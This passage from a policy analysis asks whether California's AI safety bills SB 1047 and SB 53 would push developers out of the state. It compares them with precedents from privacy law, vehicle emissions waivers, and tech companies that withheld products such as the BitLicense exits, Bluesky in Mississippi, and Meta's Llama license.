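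Roland-Holst and colleagues also gave a low estimate of 15,643 companies covered by the act, based on the revenue threshold alone. At the same cost per company, the total would be about $22 billion, though it could be higher because the estimate leaves out smaller companies that meet one of the other thresholds. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that actual costs would exceed even the published estimate. All of these are forecasts from before the act took effect, so they don't measure what companies spent.

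Even $22 billion is a lot of money, which makes the lack of any visible withdrawal more informative. Roland-Holst and colleagues' other figures help explain it. Based on advertising revenue per user, they estimated that Californians' personal information was worth more than $12 billion a year to online advertisers. An advertising company that stopped serving Californians would have lost its share of that revenue every year to avoid a mostly upfront cost.

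TechNet's warning about a competitive disadvantage came from the same study, which expected the disadvantage to be small. A local company rarely competes with companies outside California, and a large company's rivals usually have Californian customers too, so the act also covers those rivals.

### Apps and newspapers that left Europe

Economists have much better evidence on the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behavior. It has no general exemption for small companies.

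In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in launches may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer hits. Using a model of how developers enter the market and how users choose among apps, Janssen and her co-authors estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

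The estimate of exits depends heavily on timing, and Google tightened its own rules for the store during the same years, which probably accounts for some of the removals. Still, an effect this large is hard to dismiss. It is the best evidence that a market-based rule can drive products off a market, though it is evidence of withdrawal and closure, not of companies relocating.

American newspapers are a clearer example of companies withholding a service. When the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in Europe. Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, reported that August that more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in the EU. Larger national papers remained available. *USA Today* gave Europeans a stripped-down site without the usual tracking, and *The Washington Post* sold them a more expensive subscription without advertising.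 The *Los Angeles Times* lost little by blocking its few European readers, but it could hardly have blocked readers in Los Angeles when California's act took effect.

Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because much of its cost is fixed. Roland-Holst and colleagues cite the EU's own estimate that the GDPR would cost a company about €5,700 a year on average. At that cost, a developer whose game earns €1,000 a year from Europeans is better off withdrawing it from Europe. A company that earns €10 million a year from them could pay 50 times the average and lose less than 3 percent of that revenue. Fines are also a greater threat to small developers. The maximum for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and €20 million would bankrupt a small developer. Large companies also already had lawyers and engineers to do the work.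 Canayaz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Peukert and colleagues, which found that the GDPR cost Google relatively less than its rivals and let it gain market share in advertising and analytics.

Goldman's blog shows how a very small publisher might respond to the California act. The blog had more than 50,000 visitors a year and earned about $400 from Google's advertisements. Goldman wrote that he would probably turn off the advertisements if the act covered him. That would have taken the blog outside the law without moving it or blocking Californians.

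Investment in European start-ups also suffered. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* compared European ventures with those in the United States and elsewhere, and found that the European ones closed fewer deals and raised less money after the GDPR took effect. The losses were largest for companies that were new, depended on data or sold to consumers. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, covered 2014 to 2019 and compared industries that rely more on data with those that rely less, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the European industries that rely more on data, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. Some of those Americans may have invested alongside Europeans instead, so total funding may not have fallen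 as much.

These findings help opponents of SB 1047 by showing that a market-based law can still reduce investment in the place that passes it. This is probably because a young company in Paris sells first to Europeans, while one in Chicago can grow for years without selling to them. There is little such difference between American states. AI start-ups in San Francisco and Austin both sell to the whole country, so Californians probably make up a similar share of their customers, and an investor gains little by choosing the one in Austin.

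### How well the comparison fits AI safety law

SB 1047's thresholds would have exempted most companies as small as the developers of the apps that disappeared. Among the companies the bill would have covered, those that release model weights for free most resemble these developers, so the European evidence is mainly relevant to the fears about open models.

| | California privacy act | GDPR | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
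|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | $25 million in revenue, or heavy trade in personal data | No general minimum | $100 million of computing for a newly trained model | $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties |
| Can a company comply for local users alone? | Yes, for most duties | Yes, for most duties of a company based elsewhere | Not for the training duties | Not for published reports |
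| Money at risk | Up to $7,500 per intentional violation; $750 or actual damages per person after some data breaches | Up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue | Up to 30 percent of the model's computing cost, plus uncapped damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

(The dollar amounts for the privacy act are those in the original law.)

Once a company has built a system for deleting data, handling one more request costs little, so Microsoft could offer California's privacy rights to everyone. Because those rights attach to individual people, a company can also check a customer's address before granting a request, which let Facebook limit some of the rights to Californians. A developer could not have limited SB 1047's duties on model training to one state, so the privacy act is a poor guide to how it would have responded if those duties had proved expensive.

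Liability under California's privacy law can also be large. After a data breach caused by poor security, each affected Californian can claim up to $750 without proving a loss. A breach that exposed a million Californians could cost a company $750 million, more than the $500 million of damage at which some events became a critical harm under SB 1047. Companies stayed in the market despite that risk. But data breaches are common enough for insurers to price, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a model that helps someone build a weapon. A company can also reduce its exposure to breach claims by encrypting or deleting records.

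The privacy-law precedent Wiener cited in defense of SB 1047 fits SB 53 better. SB 53 imposes only disclosure duties and capped fines, so a developer it covers has less to gain from abandoning Californian customers than many companies had under the privacy act, and those companies kept serving California.

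## Vehicle emissions: a national standard, with some models kept out of the state

California's limits on car exhaust are the usual example of the California effect, and many of them became national limits. But manufacturers also kept some cars and trucks out of the state, sometimes for years, so opponents of AI safety laws can find better precedents here than in privacy law.

### How the waiver system works

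Section 209(a) of the federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Congress added the ban in 1967. By then California had its own standards and several other states were preparing theirs, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), and carmakers might have had to build different cars for different states.

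Section 209(b) makes an exception. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. The state first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. One Californian limit can therefore be looser than its federal counterpart if others are tighter. After a public hearing, the EPA can refuse the waiver on only three grounds:

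- California's determination is arbitrary.
- The state does not need separate standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards conflict with the section that governs federal ones, which among other things requires giving manufacturers enough time.

California cannot enforce a standard until it has the waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counted more than 100 requests since 1967 and one refusal. In 2008 the EPA refused a waiver for the state's first limits on greenhouse gases from cars, then granted it a year later under a new president.

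Section 177, which dates from 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without the EPA's approval. Their standards must be identical to California's, and manufacturers must get at least two years' notice. Congress later barred states from doing anything that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle". A carmaker therefore faces at most two standards, one federal and one Californian.

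New York began using California's standards with 1993 models and Massachusetts with 1995 models, according to *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) by the California Air Resources Board, the state agency that writes the standards. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California alone accounts for about 11 percent of new car sales in the United States. The board estimates that California and the states that copy it together account for 39.7 percent of new cars and 25.4 percent of new heavy vehicles. Any single rule covers a smaller share, because each state chooses which standards to copy. Only eleven states and the District of Columbia had adopted the newest car rules by late 2024, according to Axios' *State EV mandates touch off panic among automakers* (2024).

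The federal government copied California too. In a September 2026 ruling, *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell cited earlier decisions finding that the first federal emission standards came largely from California. In 1988 the state required new cars to have on-board diagnostic systems, which detect faults in emission controls, and Congress required them nationally two years later.

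So California's car standards spread only partly because companies decided that one version was cheaper than two. Federal law also let other states adopt California's standards, but only without changes. A carmaker that might have built a separate version for 11 percent of the market had much less reason to do so once the same standard covered 40 percent.

### What manufacturers kept out

For much of this history, carmakers did build two versions, and some vehicles never came to California at all.

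| Vehicles | Rule | What buyers could not get | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Corvette, California | Limits on exhaust from each car | The larger engine | 1980 model year |
| Diesel cars, California and four other states | The same nitrogen oxide limit for diesel and gasoline cars | New Volkswagen and most new Mercedes diesels | Roughly the 2004 to 2008 model years |
| Stellantis cars, 14 states | Greenhouse gas limit averaged over all cars sold | Gasoline cars from dealers' stock, unless a customer had ordered one | From about April 2023; settlement in March 2024 |
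| Heavy trucks, California | Nitrogen oxide limit and a quota for electric trucks | Many diesel trucks | 2024 and part of 2025 |
| Daimler trucks, Oregon | Quota for electric trucks | All new diesel orders | A few weeks from 20 December 2024 |

### The 49-state car

In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress and the EPA then postponed those deadlines several times, as the federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). Meanwhile, California used its waivers to set stricter limits. For 1975 models, the federal limits were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons, 15 of carbon monoxide and 3.1 of nitrogen oxides per mile, while California's were 0.9, 9 and 2.0.

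Carmakers responded with a "California car", which had extra emission equipment and often less power, and a "49-state car" for everyone else. Most models came in both versions. Manufacturers left an engine out of their California range if it could not meet the state's limits or would have sold too few cars there to justify certifying it. In 1980 Chevrolet still sold the Corvette in California, but only with a 5.0-liter engine instead of the 5.7-liter one it sold in the rest of the country. The next year it certified a 5.7-liter engine for all 50 states.

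The two-version system lost much of its purpose as federal limits caught up with California's. It lasted as long as it did because carmakers could fairly easily change one part of a car for a single state. A factory can fit a different catalytic converter to one car in ten for far less than the cost of training a second frontier model.

### Diesel cars

Diesel cars are a stronger case for opponents, because they disappeared from California's showrooms altogether. Starting with the 2004 model year, California held diesel cars to the same nitrogen oxide limit as gasoline cars, while federal rules were still loose enough for diesels to pass. Volkswagen stopped selling new diesels in California and the four northeastern states that then enforced the same limit: New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont. Mercedes-Benz sold its diesel E-Class in the other 45 states.

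Californians could not easily get around this by buying a car in Nevada. The state treats a car with fewer than 7,500 miles on it as new, and residents generally cannot register a new car that lacks California certification. These rules gave the state far more control over cars bought elsewhere than it would have over a chatbot.

Both companies returned after five years with 2009 models certified for sale in California. By then refiners were selling low-sulfur diesel fuel nationwide, which made better exhaust treatment possible. In September 2015, the EPA and the Air Resources Board revealed that Volkswagen's engines contained software that recognized an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2010, before this was known, the companies' return would have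 looked like evidence that strict standards had led them to solve the engineering problem and build a cleaner car. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017. Daimler, then the parent of Mercedes, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle similar accusations without admitting them.

A company's return to the market is therefore weak evidence that it has met the standard. Regulators at least had a numerical limit and could measure a car's emissions on the road, while SB 53 mostly relies on developers to describe their own safety practices accurately.

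### Stellantis and the gasoline cars

Stellantis, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, faced a different kind of rule. California limits the average greenhouse gas emissions of all the cars a company sells, so a company can sell high-emission models if it offsets them with cleaner ones. The first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for this rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In April 2023, Stellantis told its dealers that the states using California's rules were enforcing the limits retroactively to 2021 models, according to a report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Stellantis Limiting Availability of Gasoline Models by State Emission Rules*.

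Stellantis stopped sending gasoline-only cars to dealers in the 14 states that followed California's rules unless a customer had ordered one. Motor1 reported that dealers in the other states could now get plug-in hybrids only for a specific customer. Stellantis was moving its cleaner cars to the states where they counted toward compliance. Buyers in Texas, which had not adopted the rules, also had fewer cars to choose from on the lot.

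In a statement quoted in *Stellantis No Longer Allocating New Gas-Only Variants to Dealers in 14 States*, Stellantis said the solution was a program that judged compliance by sales in all 50 states. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen already had a similar arrangement, having voluntarily agreed with California in 2019 to cut emissions nationwide. Fiat Chrysler, which later became part of Stellantis, had sided with the federal government against the state. An Air Resources Board spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg that companies could comply using existing technology and that how they did so was a business decision.

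In December 2023 Stellantis announced layoffs at Jeep plants in Ohio and Michigan and partly blamed the "less efficient state-by-state allocation strategy". J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, quoted that explanation in *Vance Letter to Stellantis* (2023) but was surprised that a company so keen to advertise its sustainability would find the standards hard to meet. If the explanation was accurate, a Californian rule contributed to job losses in the Midwest, not in California.

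Three months later Stellantis, which had held back cars for less than a year, settled and agreed to follow a much stricter rule. It promised to meet California's requirements for zero-emission car sales through 2030 even if a court or the federal government stopped the state from enforcing them, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California announces partnership with Stellantis to further emissions reductions*. Fortune (2024) reported that zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids would have to make up 68 percent of the company's new car sales by 2030.

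### Diesel trucks in 2024 and 2025

Truck makers faced two new California rules in 2024. One cut the nitrogen oxide limit for new heavy engines by 75 percent. The other, Advanced Clean Trucks, required a rising share of the trucks each manufacturer sold to be electric or otherwise free of exhaust emissions.

The nitrogen oxide rule took effect before the engines needed to meet it were ready. Overdrive's *California dealers struggle to withstand CARB sales regulations* reported that the California Air Resources Board let manufacturers keep installing 2023 engines through March 2024, and that Paccar and Volvo announced compliant 13-liter engines in June 2024. Truck sales in the state remained depressed even then.

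The electric quota instead limited diesel sales in proportion to electric sales. If a share *q* of sales must be electric, a manufacturer can sell at most (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* diesels for each electric truck, before counting any credits. At a quota of 7 percent, that is about 13 diesels per electric truck, so a manufacturer that finds buyers for only 30 electric trucks can sell about 400 diesels, even if customers want 1,000. It can cut the price of its electric trucks to sell more of them, buy credits from a company with a surplus, or ration its diesels.

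Manufacturers both bought credits and rationed diesel trucks. Paccar bought 1,500 credits from the electric vehicle maker Rivian in 2024, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Advanced Clean Trucks Credit Summary Through the 2024 Model Year*. In Transport Topics' *CARB Rules Seen as Hindrance to Obtaining New Diesel Vehicles*, a sales director at a large West Coast distributor of Mack and Volvo trucks said the company could sell only electric trucks or a limited number of diesels. He said the heaviest electric trucks cost two to three times as much as a diesel, even with grants available.

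Dealers had complained to the board at a hearing in May 2024, and its executive officer responded in September with a memo, *California Truck Availability Analysis* (Cliff, 2024). In October the board voted unanimously to loosen the quota rule so that manufacturers could more easily supply diesels (Nieves, 2024, *California regulators loosen EV mandate amid diesel truck shortage*). In July 2025 Daimler Truck was still writing to the board about "substantial product shortages in California" (Daimler Truck North America, 2025, *Proposed Amendments to the Advanced Clean Trucks (ACT) Regulation*).

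The most abrupt withdrawal was in Oregon, which had copied the quota. On 20 December 2024 Daimler Truck paused all orders for new combustion trucks that buyers meant to register there. CDLLife's *Daimler stops selling diesel-powered semi trucks in Oregon* linked the decision to uncertainty about how the state would count credits. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company reversed the decision the following month. Volvo and Mack kept their own limits in Oregon even after the state had settled the reporting question, according to Transport Topics' *VTNA, Mack Retain Oregon Diesel Truck Sales Restrictions*. Daimler's North American truck business kept its headquarters in Portland, Oregon, even though it had paused sales of its main product in the state.

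### How Congress withdrew the permission

The largest confrontation would have been over Advanced Clean Cars II, California's newest rule, which required 35 percent of 2026 models sold in the state to be zero-emission, rising to 100 percent in 2035. Electric cars made up nearly 26 percent of new sales in California in late 2024 but much less in many of the states that had copied the rule. In March 2025 the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) warned in *Stop California's ZEV Mandate/Sales Ban on Gas-Powered Vehicles* that manufacturers would have to sell either more electric cars or fewer gasoline ones.

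Nobody found out which they would have chosen, because Congress intervened. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three of California's waivers as regulations and sent them to Congress. Congress passed resolutions revoking the waivers for Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks and the new nitrogen oxide limit, and President Trump signed them on 12 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

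California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's application, not a regulation. They add that the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had both said the act did not cover these waivers. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists no ruling on the merits as of October 2026.

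In June and July 2026 the EPA sent Congress six more waivers, one dating from 2009. In a statement on the first four, it said that earlier administrations had broken the law by never submitting them, and that it was fulfilling a statutory obligation by doing so (EPA, 2026). California sued over those four, and on 2 September Howell ordered the EPA to restore the earlier position, because the agency had always said that waivers were not regulations. The ruling may not help California recover the three waivers it lost in 2025. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers*, by the law professor Ann Carlson, points out that Congress had not yet acted on the later waivers, and that judges may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency decision.

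In July 2023 the leading truck manufacturers signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the Air Resources Board. They promised to meet California's truck rules whatever the courts decided, and the board agreed to align some of its requirements with federal ones, according to LAist's *California Strikes Deal With Truck Makers To Move Forward On Electrification Plans*. After the resolutions of 2025, the Justice Department told three of the manufacturers to stop complying with the agreement. On 11 August Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo sued California, and in October the board sued to enforce the agreement.

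A federal court then issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the board from enforcing the partnership while the case continued, because the manufacturers had raised a serious argument that the Clean Air Act preempted it. But the court refused to block several of the board's regulations. According to FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*, the board said it could still certify vehicles and engines sold in the state. The court's reasoning about preemption could also threaten the promise Stellantis made in 2024.

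Meanwhile, manufacturers kept selling in California without knowing which standard would apply. In November 2025 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked the board to confirm that it would not punish companies for selling cars that met either its emergency rules or the federal ones. The uncertainty delayed at least one product, the new X15 diesel engine from Cummins, which cited the unsettled rules.

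### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The record supports a limited version of the flight argument. Strict rules led companies to withhold some models from California, and buyers who depended on diesel cars and heavy trucks had few good substitutes. But no major carmaker gave up the California market. Because the rules applied to vehicles sold in the state, wherever the company was based, they also gave carmakers no reason to relocate. Nissan moved its American headquarters from the Los Angeles area to Tennessee in 2006, and Toyota moved its own to Texas in 2017, but both still had to meet California's standards.

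The truck and Stellantis cases fit AI law less well than opponents might hope, because those companies rationed diesel and gasoline vehicles to comply. Selling fewer of them improved the ratio or the average. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contains a quota, so a developer could not comply with either by offering Californians fewer of its models.

SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is closer to the rule that kept diesel cars out, because it would have applied to each model separately. Manufacturers had no truck engine ready when the limit for 2024 engines took effect. Similarly, Meta complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would hold developers to safety standards that did not yet exist. A developer that could not show that a model met the standard might well have withheld it from Californians until it could. Judging by the vehicle cases, that delay could have lasted from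 a few weeks to several years. SB 53, by contrast, does not require models to meet a particular level of safety.

The legal basis is also different. California's vehicle standards depend on an exception to a federal ban on state emissions standards, and the federal government has now taken away part of that exception. Congress has not banned state AI laws, so there is no waiver to revoke. A bill to displace SB 53 would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate, while the resolutions against the vehicle waivers needed only a simple majority. But AI law has no equivalent of section 177, so a state that follows California doesn't have to copy SB 53 exactly. AI developers could therefore face the patchwork of state rules that Congress prevented for carmakers in 1967. New York's RAISE Act, for example, already has a different deadline for reporting incidents.

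When a California standard became too expensive, carmakers usually asked the federal government for relief. They sought delays in the 1970s, a single national program in 2023 and repeal in 2025. Lobbying is more attractive than leaving because a company that succeeds in Congress escapes the rule and keeps its California customers. OpenAI is following the same strategy by asking for federal standards to replace state ones.

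## Cases in which technology companies did withhold products

The best support for Lofgren's prediction that developers would withhold AI models from Californians comes from cases in which technology companies did withhold products. Several online companies have blocked whole states over laws they objected to. They can do this in a day, whereas a carmaker that keeps a car out of California has to plan its factories and deliveries around that decision. The largest companies have more often left out a single feature, sometimes in markets much bigger than California.

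| Company | Rule | People in the market | What it withheld | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken and other bitcoin companies, 2015 | New York's license for virtual-currency businesses | 20 million | Whole service | Compliance cost more than the market was worth | Kraken still absent in April 2018 |
| Meta, 2022 | Biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas | 43 million | Face filters and avatars | Risk of lawsuits | Meta planned to restore them for users who opted in |
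| Bluesky, 2025 | Mississippi's age checks | 3 million | Whole service | Cost for a small team; fines per user | Adults readmitted after three and a half months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Draft EU AI Act | 450 million | Nothing | It might be unable to comply | Threat withdrawn after two days |
| Meta, from 2024 | EU privacy law, later the AI Act | 450 million | Right to build on multimodal Llama models | Unpredictable regulation | Exclusion still in force in 2026 |
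| Apple, 2024 | EU Digital Markets Act | 450 million | Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | Uncertainty about the act | Released five months after the United States |
| Apple, 2026 | EU Digital Markets Act | 450 million | Siri AI on iPhones, iPads and watches | Duty to give rival assistants equal access | Still unavailable in early November 2026 |

### Bitcoin companies in New York

In June 2015 New York's financial regulator began requiring a "BitLicense" from companies that held or exchanged virtual currency for customers. The rule covered business involving either New York or its residents, so a company based there could avoid it only by leaving the state and giving up its New York customers.

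*Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations* (Roberts, 2015) reports that ShapeShift, a currency-swapping service, cut off New York about a week after the regulator issued the final BitLicense rule. *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015) lists ten more companies that left when the deadline to apply passed in August. Some companies headquartered in the state physically moved out. The BitLicense is therefore a precedent for relocation as well as withholding, and opponents of SB 1047 could have made more use of it.

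The application fee was $5,000, but the paperwork required lawyers. Coinsetter, an exchange, spent nearly $50,000 on its application, and Bitstamp, another exchange, said its application cost about $100,000. Kraken, an exchange based in San Francisco, said the license cost more than it could hope to earn from New Yorkers. Its chief executive, Jesse Powell, also said in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York* that competition in the United States was increasing and that he saw no point in "bleeding out" over a crowded market.

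Most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase and Circle, and 22 companies had applied by mid-August. Coinsetter's chief executive told Roberts that a license might help people feel safer using the exchange. Kraken stayed out of New York. When the state's attorney general sent questionnaires to 13 exchanges in April 2018, Powell refused to answer and told CoinDesk (2018) that Kraken had gained "another dividend" from leaving the state.

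A licensing requirement also lets the regulator remove a product. Bittrex, another exchange, applied in August 2015 and kept operating in New York while it waited. In April 2019 the regulator refused the application and told Bittrex to stop doing business in the state immediately, according to the law firm Orrick. Part of the early delay was unrelated to the rule's content. Reuters' *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) reported that licensing stalled after the agency's chief left, which let rival places catch up.

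### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving a loss. At $1,000 each, a million users in Illinois could claim $1 billion. Texas has a similar law, which only the state attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

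Companies have repeatedly withheld face-scanning features from Illinois and Texas. In 2018 Google excluded both states when it offered Americans an app that matched their selfies to museum portraits, and Sony declined to sell its face-recognizing robot dog in Illinois. In May 2022 Meta turned off face filters and avatars in both states, saying it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. It denied that the features used the kind of face recognition the states' laws covered, and planned to restore them for users who opted in. Amazon also excluded both states when it added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in late 2025.

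The same companies did not withdraw their main products. Google kept offering Google Photos in Illinois, including its tool for grouping pictures by face, and agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit over the tool. Facebook, now Meta, paid $650 million to settle claims in Illinois over its photo-tagging suggestions, and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion in another settlement. Meta continued to operate in both states, which together have 43 million people. Facebook shut down its photo-recognition system in November 2021, but it did so worldwide, not only in Illinois and Texas.

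### Bluesky in Mississippi

Mississippi's HB 1126, a 2024 child safety law, requires social media platforms to verify every new account holder's age and get a parent's consent for minors. Bluesky, a social network, blocked all internet addresses in the state on 22 August 2025, soon after the Supreme Court let the law take effect. In *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (Bluesky, 2025), the company said that the penalty was up to $10,000 per user and that its small team could not spare the resources to build the required systems. For a hypothetical 20,000 users in Mississippi, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

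Dreamwidth, an online journal service, announced that it would block Mississippi users from 1 September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. Nextdoor, a network for neighbors, instead stopped Mississippians under 18 from opening accounts. Bluesky adopted a similar policy on 8 December, readmitting adults who proved their age through an outside service but still refusing to build the parental consent system or track children's activity, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

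The large platforms stayed, but none of Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X would tell the newspaper whether it was working on age checks. Meta said it was still assessing its options while the case went through the courts. The companies had some reason to wait, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written that the law was probably unconstitutional. A company with a large legal budget could risk waiting more easily than Bluesky could.

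The block also failed to keep out some users in Mississippi. Four of the six whom the newspaper interviewed got around it with a virtual private network, and another found that Bluesky worked when her phone used mobile data instead of Wi-Fi.

Bluesky was already complying with a Texas law and with a British law that required age checks only for certain content. It withdrew from a state with less than 1 percent of the American population over one demanding rule. Larger states have also lost entire services over age checks. Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites, blocked users in Texas in March 2024 and in Florida in January 2025. Its owner said that traffic in Louisiana had fallen by about 80 percent after the site began checking identity there. A company that would lose most of its customers in a state by complying has little reason to stay, however large the state.

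### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company might have to leave the European Union. A draft of the AI Act could have classed ChatGPT and the model behind it as "high risk", which would have subjected them to extra safety requirements. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He also said that OpenAI would try to comply and that the law was "not inherently flawed".

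Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", according to DW (2023). Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) called this a reversal of his threat. OpenAI still sells ChatGPT there, and in July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, cited this episode against the company the day after it warned that SB 1047 would drive people out of California. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) called the fear of a mass exodus "contrived" and wrote that OpenAI had made the same claim about the AI Act, "but it didn't happen". They also repeated Wiener's point that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state.

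Their example does more to damage OpenAI's credibility as a forecaster than to show how developers would respond to a strict law. Altman had objected to a draft that legislators later changed. The final act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high risk. Those duties took effect only in August 2025, a year after the letter, so Saunders and Kokotajlo could not yet know what developers would do. Developers stayed after that date, which is better evidence for the letter's argument.

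At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks while it made changes. OpenAI has also launched some products later in the EU than in the United States. Sora, its video generator, reached European subscribers in February 2025, about 12 weeks after it reached Americans. These interruptions were modest compared with the departure Altman described, but opponents who predicted delays instead of departures would have been right.

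### Meta's license for Llama

Meta's decision to withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU is the best precedent for opponents of California's laws, because it involves an advanced AI model, a very large market and a restriction that has lasted for years. In July 2024 the company said it would release the model "but not in the EU", citing unpredictable regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). It still offered Europeans a larger, text-only model.

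The dispute was about privacy. Meta had planned to train models on public posts from European users of Facebook and Instagram, and had sent them more than 2 billion notifications about it. It had to pause in June when regulators intervened. Britain had almost the same privacy law, but Meta still planned to release the model there because it found British regulators more predictable. This suggests that uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law mattered more than how strict the law was.

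Meta resumed training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 but did not lift the restriction. By then it had released Llama 4, whose license also excluded Europeans, and The Decoder reported that Meta now attributed the restriction to uncertainty about the AI Act. The change in explanation may mean that Meta had other motives, such as putting pressure on regulators, or that a new legal worry had replaced the old one.

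Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that the restriction applies only to companies and individuals based in the EU, and that anyone there may still use a finished product built on the models. The rule depends on a company's principal place of business, so an American company may sell such a product to Europeans and may even have staff in its European office build it.

This gives the flight argument some support, because a start-up in Paris could regain access to the models by moving its headquarters to London, even if its engineers stayed in Paris. If a developer wrote the same license for California, a San Francisco start-up would have a reason to move its headquarters to Nevada that California's law alone would not give it. Meta would be unlikely to write such a license, since its headquarters are in Menlo Park.

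### Apple's delayed features

In June 2024 Apple said European users would have to wait for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and two screen-sharing features. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024) quoted Apple blaming uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones on 31 March 2025, five months after American ones. One of the screen-sharing features, which shows an iPhone's display on a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU that September, a year after its release elsewhere.

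Apple announced another delay in June 2026, saying in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple argued that regulators would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps. It had proposed making Siri AI available from the start and introducing an intermediary program over 18 months that would give rivals the same abilities more safely. Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no release date this time.

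The European Commission rejected that account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the act stopped Apple from launching new products and that the company had asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during the exemption. The two accounts are compatible, because Apple could lawfully launch Siri AI at any time but would then have to open the same functions to competitors.

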